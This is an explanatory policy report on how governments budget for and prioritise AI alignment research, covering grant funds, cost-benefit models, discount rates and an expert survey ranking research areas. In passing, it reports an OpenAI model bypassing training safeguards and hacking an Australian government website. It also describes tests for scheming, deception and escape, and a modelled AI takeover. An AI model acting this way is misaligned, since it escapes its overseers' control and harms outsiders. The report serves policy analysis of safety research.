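# How governments can evaluate and prioritise the AI alignment research they fund

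## What governments fund and why it is hard to judge

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and to keep them safe where they do not. The companies that build the systems do a good deal of this research, and charitable foundations fund more. Governments began funding it too in about 2024. The most prominent public funder is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests new AI models, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers.

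### What the money buys

The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's grant fund for alignment, asks applicants to address two questions, which are set out in the Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Four kinds of work are examples of how researchers approach these questions.

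Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers set by a training procedure, not by a programmer, so nobody can look up why it gave a particular answer. Researchers record the activity inside the model as it runs and try to match patterns in that activity to concepts or steps of reasoning. With a good enough method, an inspector could detect when a model's reassuring answer does not fit its internal activity.

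Other researchers work on overseeing systems that outperform their overseers. People cannot check a proof, a long computer program or a military plan that they cannot follow. One approach is to have a second system check the first in a form that people can read. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building such a system, called Scientist AI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops its own aims.

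Evaluation of dangerous behaviour is closer to product testing. Testers give a model a task and an opportunity to cheat, deceive its user or leave the environment it is supposed to stay in, and record how often it does so. An evaluation measures a problem but doesn't fix it, which matters when reading budgets because testing is a main activity of the government AI institutes.

Governments also fund theoretical work. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have a grant from the Alignment Project to apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. A developer can build an AI system to forget, which gives whoever sets the rules an option they do not have with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, study the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Developers currently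 cannot predict which of many possible models a training run will produce. The Stanford project will test, at meaningful scale, an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and examine whether developers could use that to steer training away from misaligned models.

An evaluation of an AI system can produce a numerical result within weeks, but it may be years before anyone builds a system to which a theory of incentives for systems that remember and forget applies.

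### Why companies supply some of it, and too little

A public good benefits people who did not pay for it, so private actors supply too little of it. Published alignment research fits this definition well because once a team publishes a way to catch deceptive models, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. The developer that paid for the research bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

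Much of the harm from a misbehaving system also falls on people who have no dealings with its developer. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Australian taxpayers had no say in that training run and receive none of OpenAI's earnings from it.

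A hypothetical case shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a piece of research costs £10m, and three developers would use the result, averting £60m of expected harm. Without the research, £12m of that harm would fall on the developers, £4m each, in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers, and £48m would fall on outsiders. No developer will pay £10m to save itself £4m. The three could profitably share the bill, because together they would save £12m, but each does better still if the other two pay. A trade body could fix this. Now suppose the developers' own losses are only £2m each, with the total still at £60m. Together they would save only £6m, so even a perfectly run industry consortium would turn down the research, although it is worth six times its cost. Getting it done would then require public money, regulation or liability law.

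Companies still do alignment research because it can improve their products, and a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. If the research also brought one developer £7m in extra profit, that developer would gain £11m in total and would pay the £10m cost alone. Companies therefore most readily supply the alignment research that improves what they sell. This research is also the most likely to have a large capability spillover, which is the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful.

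Access is another reason. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant of $7.5m (about £5.6m) to the Alignment Project, says that developers are uniquely placed to do work that depends on the most advanced models and large amounts of computing power. It says they have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. It adds that outside work matters most if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. This is the company's own account, unsupported by any measurement of the shortfall, but it is consistent with the theory's prediction that firms neglect work whose payoff is distant and hard to keep to themselves.

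The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, makes a different case for public funding. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, he calls trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and says that alignment research tackles it. This is a weaker reason for public funding than harm to outsiders, because developers profit from adoption and so have their own reason to pay for work that builds trust. The argument still has some force, because an accident at one company can damage confidence in all of them, and each will then spend too little on preventing accidents.

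### Who pays, and how much

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15m and reached £27m in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round funded over 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1m. Business News Wales reported at the launch that Amazon Web Services was also offering up to £5m in computing credits. Companies and foundations provided part of the £27m, including about a fifth from OpenAI.

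Sums for whole institutes are larger and harder to interpret. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, puts the AI Security Institute's funding at £240m in 2025 and its annual budget at about £66m. It puts the funding of the Institute's American counterpart at $10m a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120m for the AI Security Institute, to cover testing, research and technical standards. Separately, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research, has a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

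Canada channels its funding largely through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government awarded CIFAR C$27m for a safety research programme, which spent C$2.4m on 12 projects in 2025. The government also promised C$1m to the Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025). *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that this money supports four Canadian projects at up to C$165,000 a year each. A national strategy released in June 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Canada’s AI For All Strategy*, includes C$50m to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The available figure for Australia comes from a software company's guide, SoftwareSeni's *Australia’s AI Safety Institute Explained*, so it deserves less confidence than the British and Canadian figures.

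| Public funder | Sum | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Alignment Project (with companies and foundations) | over £27m | July 2025 to February 2026 | Alignment only | AI Security Institute |
| UK, ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59m | Announced 2024 | One research programme on AI safety | Transformer |
| UK, AI Security Institute | £240m; about £66m a year | 2025 | Testing, research, grants | Mint |
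| UK, AI Security Institute | additional £120m | October 2026 | Testing, research, standards | HM Treasury |
| Canada, CIFAR programme | C$27m | In place by February 2025 | AI safety, broadly defined | Davidson |
| Canada, share in the Alignment Project | C$1m | July 2025 | Alignment only | Government of Canada |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50m | June 2026 | Research, model evaluations, monitoring | Mondaq |
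| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m | December 2025 | Testing, risk assessment, advice | SoftwareSeni |
| US, counterpart of the UK institute | about $10m a year | September 2026 | Model testing | Mint |

The table has no row for the European Union, which funds research mainly through its multi-year programme, Horizon Europe. The Union may still fund alignment research.

The sums in the column can't be meaningfully added up, because Canada's C$1m is part of the £27m, some figures are yearly and others are not, and most rows cover much more than alignment. The Canadian programme shows how broad "AI safety" can be. Its remit runs from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to the loss of human control, and one of its projects helps civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that it would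 begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term danger from AI far more intelligent than people. Headline figures can cover even more. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, counts over C$200m in commitments, including money for three general AI research institutes as well as the safety institute. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, describes a White House pledge made in July 2026 that is for using AI in science, not for making it safe.

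Philanthropy has recently overtaken the public funds devoted solely to alignment. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder and also Transformer's own main funder, spent around $12m on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. In July 2026 the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, granted $160m, more than 13 times as much, to a single non-profit, Resolution. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108m is the base grant and the other $52m depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is three times the Alignment Project's £27m, which is about $36m at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement. The foundation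 took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

The main unknown is how much companies spend. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research but gives no sum. Any figure would also depend on where a company draws the line between making a model safe and making it useful. A finance ministry therefore sets its budget without knowing how much funding the research already receives.

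### The decisions to be made

Arguments about public funding for alignment often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. A critic of one weak grant may have no quarrel with the budget, and a good case for the budget does not rescue the grant. There are seven decisions to keep apart:

1. The total budget. Alignment competes with hospitals and schools, and also with other protection against AI risks: HM Treasury announced £165m for biosecurity on the same day as the Institute's £120m.
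2. The research areas. Here the usual criteria are importance, which is how much harm would be avoided if a research problem were solved and the solution used, and tractability, which is how much progress a stated sum would buy. Statistics on either barely exist, so funders turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from specialists.
3. Whether a single programme is worth its cost. Appraisers need a price for the harm avoided, often by way of the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses in appraisal for preventing one expected death. They also need the programme's additionality, the share of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the public money.
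4. The mix. A portfolio is the whole set of funded projects, judged together and not one by one. A project that looks poor alone can earn its place through option value, the worth of being able to use or expand something later if it turns out to be needed.
5. The instrument: grants, an institute, a prize or something else. Even within grants the forms vary. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays £50,000 to £200,000 a project, in arrears and against milestones, and a separate scheme with 20 projects on society's resilience to AI failures.
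6. The projects. Funders commonly want a theory of change from each applicant, the stated chain of steps from a grant to the benefit it is meant to produce. The Challenge Fund also wants research that would not otherwise occur, which makes additionality a test for each project.
7. Continuation. Some funders build in a stage gate, a scheduled point at which a programme must meet stated conditions to receive further money. Others decide as they go. The AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that applications for another round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, and later that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

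Governments rarely make these decisions in order. A minister who announces a new institute has chosen the funding instrument first, and has also largely decided to keep funding it, because an institute has to pay salaries for years.

### Where ordinary appraisal breaks down

Government economists normally forecast the benefits of spending from similar past spending, then compare the forecast with what happened. For a bypass, for example, they can count vehicles, minutes saved and accidents. Three features of alignment research make this method unworkable.

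Research meant to prevent major AI accidents is hard to judge because, when accidents are rare, a period without one is weak evidence that the research worked. Suppose a hypothetical programme, if it works, halves the yearly chance of a major accident from 2% to 1%, and ten years then pass without one. The chance of this is 90.4% (0.99^10) if the programme worked and 81.7% (0.98^10) if it did nothing. An evaluator who started at even odds should now put the probability that the programme worked at 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817), or 52.5%, which is only two and a half points higher than before. Flood defences pose the same difficulty, but there engineers can also use long records of river levels.

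Evaluators can count smaller incidents such as the Australian one, which helps somewhat. But the count also rises with the number of systems in use and with how hard people look for incidents, and fewer small incidents need not mean a lower chance of a large one.

The systems that alignment research targets may not exist yet. The AI Security Institute considers today's methods for training and controlling AI likely to be insufficient for future systems, and points to early signs of trouble in small-scale experiments. Researchers must therefore test their ideas on present models and argue that the results will carry over. They can be wrong because later systems work differently, and OpenAI acknowledges that fundamental breakthroughs may change the problem. They can also be right but finish too late for the work to be useful. In the meantime, a funder has to rely on a proxy measure, something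 it can observe now in place of a benefit it cannot. Even ten years later, an auditor cannot tell from unused results alone whether the funder chose badly or sensibly insured against systems that never came.

Finally, the users are a few private developers. A new crop variety has thousands of possible buyers, and sales show what they think of it. A technique for training advanced models safely can be applied at full scale by perhaps half a dozen organisations. They decide in private whether to use it, and they are not bound by any grant agreement with a university. The paper describing the technique can be cited just as often whether or not any of them changes how it trains its models.

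Alignment research has few potential users, which makes them easier to reach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project, so its researchers can reach people who could apply their results. But these companies are also helping to fund research that might show their products to be unsafe or costly to fix. OpenAI says that its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects.

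## How large the budget should be

Published attempts to work out how much to spend on AI risk start from a price for preventing a death. Economists infer this price from small risks, either by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety or by looking at the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) explains that the usual unit is a reduction of about 1 in 10,000 in the chance of dying this year. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for that reduction, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. That $10m is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size.

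If a life is valued at $10m, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) spreads this value over two decades and suggests that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

The right budget depends on how much a programme would lower the risk, because people would pay the full $100,000 only to eliminate it entirely. A hypothetical programme that costs each person $1,000 and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% would break even, since the reduction is worth 0.01% of $10m, or $1,000. If it lowers the risk only to 0.995%, the benefit is $500 and its budget should be zero, even if the original 1% risk is frightening.

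Applying a price for small risks to large ones is also a problem. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk cannot easily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, because the money would have to come out of rent and food. A model of the total budget has to allow for this.

### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a society that spends a share of GDP every year until a single moment of danger. The spending lowers consumption now but raises the chance that people live to consume later. His baseline ignores future generations, so the case for spending rests on the self-interest of people already alive.

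Jones's March 2025 paper gives these baseline values. The starting risk, R, is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk (f = 0.5). Effectiveness, q, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, and it is also 0.5. The dangerous period, T, lasts ten years. A life worth $10m equals about 180 years of average American consumption, which is $56,000 a year. Jones reduces the 180 to about 122, which is V, by discounting the future at 1% a year and allowing for the fewer years a 40-year-old will have left when the danger comes.

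The risk that remains after spending is

R × (1 − f + f × e^(−kx)), where k = −T × ln(1 − q).

At the baseline k is 6.93. The exponential term means that each additional dollar buys less safety than the one before. The best x then satisfies

e^(kx) = k × f × R × V × (1 − x)².

The last factor reflects the fact that people who have already given up some consumption miss each further dollar more. If k × f × R × V is 1 or less, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, and the best budget is zero. At the baseline, the product is 4.23 and the best x is 15.8% of GDP. Jones also changes one input at a time.

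| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5m | 8.3 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

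More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as in the 80% row, because the job takes less money.

The best budget is well above zero in all of these cases, but it drops to zero abruptly as the starting risk falls. With the other baseline values unchanged, the formula gives 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%, 2.7% at 0.3%, 0.6% at 0.25%, and zero below about 0.24%. Under Jones's own rule of thumb, which rounds k down to 5, the cut-off is 0.33%. The budget drops just as abruptly when spending is less effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP; at 16% it is 1.7%, and at 15% it is zero.

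Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

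The zeros are not a one-in-three case for doing nothing, because a government has to set one budget without knowing which draw is true, and in this model the best budget depends only on the average risk. Someone who gives equal odds to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 1.9% should spend exactly as much as someone who is sure the risk is 1%.

In the short version of his argument, Jones multiplies three numbers: the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, the risk itself, and the value of life in years of consumption. The paper and his August 2025 slides use 0.01 × 1% × 180, which is 1.8%. His slides from a month earlier use 0.1 × 0.1% × 180, which is also 1.8%. The earlier slides assume a tenth of the risk and spending that is ten times as effective at reducing it, so the matching results are not evidence for either set of inputs.

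### A problem with the units

All these percentages depend on an accounting step that looks wrong. In the baseline in Jones's August slides, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs each American $85,000, but at $10m a life, the reduction is worth $25,000 to each of them. A smaller programme would be only slightly better value, yet the formula gives a budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

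The discrepancy comes from the units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of spending when he compares the cost with the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. This omits nine-tenths of the cost. Including all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten, and at 0.42 the best baseline budget is zero.

With the other inputs unchanged, the starting risk then has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. At 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best budget is again 8.3% of GDP a year. A finance ministry that shares those researchers' view can still defend a very large budget, but one that starts from the cautious 1% cannot, unless safety is much cheaper to buy than Jones assumes. The simulations use the same accounting, so their averages are also too high.

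### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley do assume that safety is much cheaper. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose American measures costing less than $400bn over a decade, and expect these to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

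The world population is under nine billion, so if a global catastrophe occurs, each American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7m each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27tn. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646bn, comfortably above the cost. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. They consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8m a life and a 3% discount rate more realistic. With those inputs, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

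Shulman and Thornley mean their figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk to be cautious, since it is a fifth of their best estimate, but they support it with an illustration rather than evidence. They picture a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the cautious figure leaves little room for error.

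At Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points takes about a third of a year's US GDP, or $10tn. Shulman and Thornley assume it costs 25 times less. With a starting risk of 1% and all ten years of cost included, Jones's formula gives a best budget of about 1.3% of GDP a year if it uses their figure, and zero if it uses his own. The dispute over whether society should spend 1% of GDP is therefore mostly about how much it costs to reduce the risk, which neither paper measures.

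We can also learn little about AI in particular from their result. Of the roughly $320bn in costs that they itemise, about $300bn is for biosecurity, and AI safety and governance together get at most $10bn. A package can pass the test even if one of its components is useless. To pass alone, on the cautious values, $10bn for AI would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Nobody can tell a reduction that small from no reduction at all, so a government can't use the calculation to avoid funding work that achieves nothing.

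A country with a fifth of America's population, roughly Britain's size, would gain about $129bn from the same measures at the same values, so it would be foolish to pay $400bn for them alone. Shulman and Thornley give a similar example for the United States, in which a $1tn measure that achieved the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for one country but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. Preventing a global catastrophe also benefits people in other countries, so a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little, for the same reason that a single company does.

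### Much higher estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at far larger figures than Jones. They imagine that AI has taken over the main decisions in society and people can no longer interfere. The economy then grows explosively if the AI's goals fit human welfare, and humanity dies out if they don't. They estimate the share of consumption that a planner acting for everyone would give up every year, for ever, to make the good outcome certain.

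With economic growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction a century later. These results assume that people keep benefiting a good deal from extra wealth however rich they become. If they benefit less, as most estimates of risk aversion imply, the planner would give up almost all consumption or would prefer not to build the technology.

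Sacrificing 87.5% of income would be less drastic in an economy growing by 30% a year than it would be today. After about seven years of that growth, people who gave up that share would be consuming as much as they did at the start.

Growiec and Prettner also apply their method to the estimate of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. They conclude that even on his estimate the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. This does not follow, because the calculation assumes that an AI takeover happens, then adds a 1% chance that the system's goals are wrong from the outset and a 1% chance that they go wrong later and cannot be corrected. The combined risk is about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's figure. In the paper's own illustration of his view, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening.

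The larger limitation for setting a budget is that the model assumes the planner's payment always works. It does not relate the amount spent to the risk removed, so its results show what a perfect solution, which does not exist, would be worth.

### The rules that officials follow

HM Treasury's Green Book, which British officials use to appraise spending, has no special test for rare disasters. An appraiser multiplies the harm by its probability, as with any uncertain benefit, and then discounts the result because it lies in the future. The Treasury's 2026 *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate for short-term proposals at 3.5% a year after inflation.

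The 3.5% discount rate has three parts: 0.5 points for impatience, 2 because people are expected to be richer later and need the money less, and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. The last part makes sense for a bridge, since a catastrophe could leave no one to use it, but less sense for research meant to prevent the catastrophe.

The Treasury has been revising these rules. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* recorded complaints that officials overemphasised benefit-cost ratios and had little guidance on schemes meant to transform a place or an industry. The Green Book of February 2026 changes how officials apply the method, but London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* says the analytical foundations are consistent with earlier editions.

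The 2025 review also led to an independent study of the discount rate, published in June 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend a standard rate of 3% for the first 30 years. They recommend 1.5% for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that protect society against severe shocks and pay off most when people are worst off. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A department would have to persuade HM Treasury that its project qualifies for the lower rate. The recommendations are not government policy in themselves, and anyone preparing a business case can check HM Treasury's published response to see which ones it has accepted.

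Alignment research seems to qualify for the lower rate because it aims to avert a disaster. A sceptical Treasury official could answer that AI systems capable of causing a disaster will probably also have made the country much richer. If the research mainly prevents moderate losses in a rich society, its benefits come in good times and the standard rate applies. The lower rate is justified if the research prevents collapse, since it then acts as insurance. A department that wants the 1.5% rate should therefore specify which harms it expects the research to prevent.

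Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations tells US agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. Those rates date from 2003. The Biden administration replaced them with 2% in 2023, but President Trump ordered the 2003 guidance reinstated in January 2025. That guidance was written for regulations, so applying it to research budgets is an analogy.

| Annual rate | Origin | £1bn of harm avoided in 10 years is worth today | In 20 years |
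|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Freeman and Groom, social insurance | £862m | £742m |
| 3% | Freeman and Groom, standard projects | £744m | £554m |
| 3.5% | HM Treasury, 2026 guidance | £709m | £503m |
| 7% | Higher US rate | £508m | £258m |

Moving from the highest discount rate to the lowest raises the value of a benefit ten years away by 70%. That could be enough to justify a borderline proposal, but it is small compared with the 25-fold gap between the two assumptions about what a dollar of prevention achieves. Unlike the discount rate, effectiveness is not a figure officials can look up.

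A standard discount rate may be unsuitable for something as large as human extinction. For the biggest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials model the effect on welfare explicitly, as Jones attempts to do.

### From a share of GDP to a research budget

Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310bn a year. Jones told him he could not give the exact figure but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his August slides, Jones calls a third of 1%, about $100bn, straightforward to justify. Even if he is right, governments should not necessarily give alignment researchers $100bn a year.

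Jones writes about mitigation, which covers anything that lowers the risk. His slides suggest slowing down AI development and concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research, as well as funding safety research. Mitigation is therefore much broader than a grant programme. In his opening comparison, the United States "spent" 4% of GDP on Covid-19, mainly by losing output when people stayed at home, and very little of that passed through a research council. Likewise, if the cheapest way to reduce AI risk is to delay a dangerous system by a year, most of the cost will be the benefits people go without during the delay. Research competes with such measures for a share of the total, but it can also make them cheaper, for instance by showing which systems need delaying.

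Research also reduces risk only if it produces a method that works and developers adopt it in time. Suppose a $10bn programme has a 10% chance of producing such a method, there is a 30% chance that developers would then adopt it in time, and adoption would remove a twentieth of a 1% risk. Multiplying these gives an expected reduction of 0.0015 percentage points, which is almost exactly the break-even point for Shulman and Thornley's $10bn. If any one of the three estimates were halved, the programme would fail the test. All three are guesses, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten on each.

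The case for other protective spending sometimes rests on stronger evidence. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century and that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32bn a year, a calculation that doesn't require forecasting unprecedented events. A minister dividing a fixed sum between biosecurity and alignment can check the first part of that argument against history. The only argument on the side of alignment is that the risk may be larger and the existing spending smaller.

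### How fast the field can grow

A budget can fund only as much research as there are people and equipment to do it. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. The field has grown since, but it does not have the 200,000 researchers that $100bn a year would pay for at $500,000 each, including their computing.

Growth takes time because newcomers learn from experienced researchers, whose time is limited. Suppose a field of 2,000 people could expand by 40% a year without a fall in quality, which would be fast for any science. At $500,000 per person, it could use $1bn in the first year. After ten years it would have about 58,000 people and could use $29bn, less than a third of Jones's $100bn.

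A government that increases funding faster than this mostly raises prices. If it doubles the field's budget in a year and the number of capable researchers rises by only 20%, spending per researcher goes up by two-thirds. Some of the extra money may buy useful computing power, but the rest goes to higher salaries or to projects that reviewers would have rejected a year earlier. Buying computing power is quicker than adding researchers, but it is useful only if researchers have good experiments to run.

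Funders already behave as if this limit matters. About a third of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution depends on hiring and computing needs. CIFAR spent less than a tenth of its safety money on projects in 2025, though a multi-year programme would start slowly anyway.

In Jones's model, annual spending should be higher if the danger is five years away than if it is twenty years away, but a field cannot train many people in five years. A government that expects the danger that soon therefore has to rely more on researchers who can switch from neighbouring subjects, and on measures other than research. A government that expects it in twenty years can pay for doctoral places now and have experienced researchers when it needs them.

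Next year's budget is therefore easier to set than the ideal share of GDP. The British AI Security Institute's annual budget of about £66m is roughly 0.2% of the amount that 1% of Britain's GDP would provide. Anyone who believes that alignment research works at all, and that the risk is more than negligible, will want to spend more than that, so a government can raise the budget without first settling whether the ideal is 1% or 15% of GDP. The practical limit is how much good work the field can take on. A government can increase funding each year and watch for signs of strain, such as pay rising faster than headcount or falling standards among the last projects funded. Someone who thinks the research does not work will want to spend nothing, whatever value they place on a statistical life.

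## Ranking research areas with expert judgement

Governments rely largely on specialists' judgement to divide their alignment budgets among research areas. Two groups have published numerical rankings based on such judgements, with enough of their working for readers to check how reliable the numbers are.

### The IAPS survey

The broader ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divide technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, from monitoring AI agents to the mathematics of training. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had published in these areas, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and could skip any area.

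Raters marked their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area", and then using the solutions, would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10bn of economic damage. The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million", spent over two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average marks to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the top 15 areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

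| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deceit, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for overseeing and tracking AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
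| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing systems of many agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems of many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
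| 11 | Safety of interactions among many agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

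O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as work on better tests for dangerous abilities. They recommend that funders with less than $10m to spend over two years pay for independent tests of this kind, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test beds for many agents working together. Tests naturally score well on these questions because a team can build one within two years and show that it works. But a test doesn't fix the problems it finds, so respondents had to assume that somebody would act on the result.

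O'Brien and colleagues meant to list only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the safety of interactions among agents (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50) both score below 4 on tractability. Applying the rule would keep the list at 15 areas, replacing these two with transparency and communication protocols, in 16th place, and pluralistic value alignment (fitting AI to people whose values differ), in 19th. The error matters most for how models reason, which they also list among the important areas that $10m would advance least.

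That second list has nine areas, all averaging at least 4 for importance. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, has the widest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). Supply-chain integrity, which means protecting the components of an AI system from tampering, is next, with 4.57 and 3.00. Most of the others are also security engineering, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out, is closer to alignment and scored 4.25 and 3.25.

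A low tractability mark here means only that $10m over two years would not achieve much. A government can spend ten times as much for five times as long, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest coordinated programmes of two to five years for the security areas. But they did not ask what a larger sum would achieve, so a ministry that wants to follow this advice should first ask specialists.

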